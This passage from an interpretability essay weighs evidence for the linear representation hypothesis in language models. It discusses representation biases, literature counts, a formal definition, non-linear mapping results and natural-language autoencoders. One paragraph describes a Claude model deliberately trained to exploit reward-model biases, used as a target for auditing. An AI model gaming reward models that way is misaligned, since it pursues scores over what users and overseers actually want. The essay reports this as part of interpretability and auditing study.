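Nobody has measured how much harder non-linear features are to find in a language model, but one set of experiments measured a related bias in small networks, using tasks the researchers had designed. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about a list of binary inputs. The answer to the easy question was a linear function of the inputs, and the answer to the hard one was highly non-linear. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs.

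At the last layer before the answers, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%. A method that looks for the directions with the most variation would find the easy property and probably miss the hard one, although the network needs both equally. Sparse autoencoders have a milder form of this weakness because they are trained to reduce squared error, and representing a property with a tenth of the variation reduces that error by only a tenth as much.

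Part of the difference arises because networks learn easy properties first. In the original experiments, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), training the hard property to completion before starting on the easy one narrowed the gap, but the easy property still dominated. Another cause is that something like an exclusive-or can be computed in several ways that don't translate into each other. A network can mix them, which spreads the property thinly over many dimensions. Common properties also took up more of the activations than rare ones. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers.

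These experiments don't give us the missing number for the table, because they use "linear" to describe how a property depends on the input, while the linear representation hypothesis is about how the network stores the property. At the layer in question, a weighted sum could read both the linear and the non-linear property. The experiments do show that two features can matter equally to a network's behaviour and differ tenfold in how much of the activation they occupy. Nobody has shown that networks use non-linear codes mainly for complicated or rare properties, but if they do, those codes will also be hard to find because they occupy little of the activation.

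In the 2024 experiments, a linear probe could also read the easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. So for properties this simple, a successful probe is weak evidence that the network has learned the property, and even weaker evidence that training favours linear codes.

### How often papers test the hypothesis

The literature as a whole might seem to offer a better sample than any one study. Lee and colleagues searched for papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis" and found 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. They sorted a selection by what the papers do with it:

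| Use of the hypothesis | Papers |
|---|---|
| reports linear examples | 11 |
| reports counterexamples | 6 |
| studies when linearity holds | 1 |
| applies a statistical test | 2 |
| assumes it to justify a method | 38 |
| assumes it to derive theory | 5 |

A few papers appear in more than one row. In this selection, about twice as many papers assume the hypothesis as test it. Its growing popularity therefore mostly reflects how useful linear methods are. A researcher who has read dozens of papers built on it may have read only a few that could have contradicted it.

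Concluding from the 11 papers and the 6 that a third of features are non-linear would be just as wrong. A counterexample to a popular hypothesis is easier to publish than one more example in its favour, so this selection effect works in the opposite direction and favours non-linear findings. Papers can also differ in how many features they report, from a single curve to millions of directions.

The positive results also overlap. Lee and colleagues list twelve studies with linear findings, six of which used Llama 2 models. Two studies tested the same set of relations, including gender, translation and country–capital pairs, in the same 7-billion-parameter model. The calculation for the 100 concepts treated every result as a separate piece of evidence, but repeated tests of the same few concepts provide less evidence than separate results would.

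The two papers with statistical tests don't settle the matter either. One found that attributes such as gender, age and occupation combine by addition better than they would if matched to the activations at random. That result shows there is some linear structure, but not how much non-linear structure there is as well.

### Naming the model, layer, feature and data

Lee and colleagues argue that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" isn't a well-defined question. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because a supporter can answer any counterexample by saying that it wasn't one of the "some" features. They propose that each claim should name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ keep the average error within a stated tolerance $\varepsilon$:

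$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\text{error}\big(W a(x)+b,\; y(x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for text $x$, $y(x)$ is the feature's true value, and the average is taken over the dataset $D$. That the model *uses* the representation is a separate claim, and testing it requires an intervention.

Each finding then settles only one case. Different data can create a new case, even for a feature with the same name. One study of gender tested whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", while another looked for gender bias in sentences about a nurse. A positive result in the first gives us little evidence about the second. New models also keep adding cases. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe doesn't change overnight while researchers are gathering evidence about it.

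Researchers can still generalise after naming these four things. They can estimate the share of features that are linear by drawing many cases at random from a defined group, such as all the concepts in an encyclopedia, at every layer of one model. They can't get that estimate from cases they picked because they expected to find a direction.

The formula also allows curves, because the true value $y(x)$ can be a list of numbers. A circle of weekdays therefore passes the test, and a tally of claims in this form would count it as linear. Such a tally would be evidence about features that are non-linear in sense (c), but not about those that are non-linear in sense (a).

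### Why non-linear claims need stricter tests

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when researchers drop the restriction to linear methods.

Researchers can test whether a network follows a certain algorithm by taking the part of an activation that should hold an intermediate result and replacing it with the same part from another text. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network follows it. They define the parts by first transforming the activation, usually with a rotation, which keeps every part a flat subspace. Sutter and colleagues allowed any reversible transformation, and proved that under fairly mild assumptions one can then fit any algorithm to any network that solves the task.

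They assume, among other things, that different texts always produce different activations. Each activation therefore identifies its text, and a flexible enough map can use it to put whatever the algorithm needs in the right place, regardless of how the network works.

They also trained such maps on Pythia language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checked whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned and output the other name. Non-linear maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task. The model with 410 million parameters began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer non-linear map fitted nearly perfectly at every stage of training. The linear map's fit improved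 roughly in step with the model's performance.

Sutter and colleagues say that this last result intuitively favours the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear map sometimes did better than the model itself, so it too may have learned some of the task.

These results give researchers a good reason to begin with linear methods. There is also reason to demand more evidence for non-linear features, because a claim to have found one is nearly empty if the encoding can be arbitrarily complicated. But needing more evidence doesn't make non-linear features any rarer. If researchers accept a linear feature after one successful probe but require far more evidence for a non-linear one, the non-linear features that do exist will take longer to enter the literature and be counted.

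There is also no need to ban non-linear maps completely. The non-linear map failed on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, which exposed its fit as empty. Comparison with a random network exposes this too. The number helix and the onion code were also specific enough for an experiment to refute, unlike an unrestricted map.

### Searching with words instead of directions

A newer method uses neither fixed directions nor labels chosen in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. The first receives an activation in place of an ordinary token and describes it in a few paragraphs. The second uses only that description to rebuild the activation. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

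Neither copy has to treat the activation as a sum of directions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the method "may in principle" reach non-linearly stored information that sparse autoencoders and linear probes would miss. If models held a lot of such information, the descriptions might contain many things that the linear tools had never found.

The descriptions generally matched the latents of sparse autoencoders well, although the comparison is rough because the descriptions are often more specific. They preserved enough information to reconstruct 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models, leaving 20% to 40% unaccounted for.

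In one test, the method did find something that a sparse autoencoder missed. The researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The sparse autoencoder had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. The written descriptions mentioned that idea, and sometimes even the invented Oxford study from which the model had learned it.

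The sparse autoencoder probably missed a linear feature that was too rare in its training data, like the coffee shops in Olah's argument. This is a simpler explanation than a hidden non-linear feature. The training data left out documents about the invented study, whereas an audit in earlier work succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included them. The network that wrote the descriptions had already learned about the study, because it was a copy of the specially trained model.

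The method also has the weakness of any powerful probe, because the network that writes the descriptions can infer things that aren't in the activation. Many of its specific claims about the text were false, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. Even a true claim may be a good guess rather than something read from the activation. And the descriptions don't show how the model stores the information, so we couldn't tell from even a perfect description of a weekday whether the model represents the weekdays as a circle.

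The method could still help with the sampling problem. Researchers could collect concepts from many descriptions, keep those they can check against the text, and train a linear and a non-linear probe for each. The sample would still leave out anything a model can't describe, but it would be much closer to the first of the three cases than a list of latents is, because nobody would have chosen the concepts for having a direction.

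The results so far are weak evidence against models storing a large amount of hidden non-linear information, because the researchers designed the method to audit models and didn't check which concepts in the descriptions a linear probe couldn't detect.

### Different odds for each sense of "non-linear"

The linear findings barely change the odds that there are features that are non-linear in sense (a). Researchers are about equally likely to find a probe or a latent for Monday whether the weekdays lie on a circle or have seven separate directions. Tiling makes the count of linear features even weaker evidence, since each tiled curve adds many items to it.

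Searches for curves are more relevant, and researchers have found curves in most of the places they expected them, such as days, numbers, ages and colours. This sample is also biased, because researchers picked concepts with a natural order or cycle. A landmark or a coding error has no such order, so there is little reason to expect a curve for it. Searches that didn't start from chosen concepts have found only a few clear cases. Curves are therefore probably normal for ordered quantities, but their share of all features is unknown.

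The linear findings do more to lower the odds of sense (b), codes that break addition or scaling. Steering at several strengths could have exposed such codes. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the emotion readings predicted how strongly each vector would change the model's preferences, which would be surprising if the vector's length stood for something else. The theoretical arguments about interference are also strongest here. Braun adds that transformers regularly rescale their activations, which may favour codes based on direction. Rescaling erases anything a model stores in the overall length of an activation, but it wouldn't erase an onion code, because all the layers shrink or grow together and keep their relative sizes.

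These tests mostly cover concepts that affect the output straight away, rather than information that a model packs away and unpacks many layers later. Standard probes missed the onion code, and a similar code in a language model would probably never be counted as non-linear. The chance of detecting this kind of storage may be close to zero, so the long list of linear features barely lowers the odds that it exists.

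Comparisons of linear and non-linear probes directly test only sense (c). Suppose there is a 10% chance that no weighted sum can read a concept, and a comparison would detect this 70% of the time. If the linear probe does just as well as the non-linear one, the chance falls to about 3%. If the comparison had so little data that it would detect this only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. The comparisons on places, dates and the 113 datasets lie somewhere in this range. Together they make it fairly unlikely that common, labelled concepts are often non-linear in this sense at the layers researchers probed.

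Most studies in which linear maps failed on rare facts did not test a non-linear map for comparison. Until someone does, we have little reason to lower the odds that a model stores such facts, like the constellation of an obscure star, in a form that no linear map can read.
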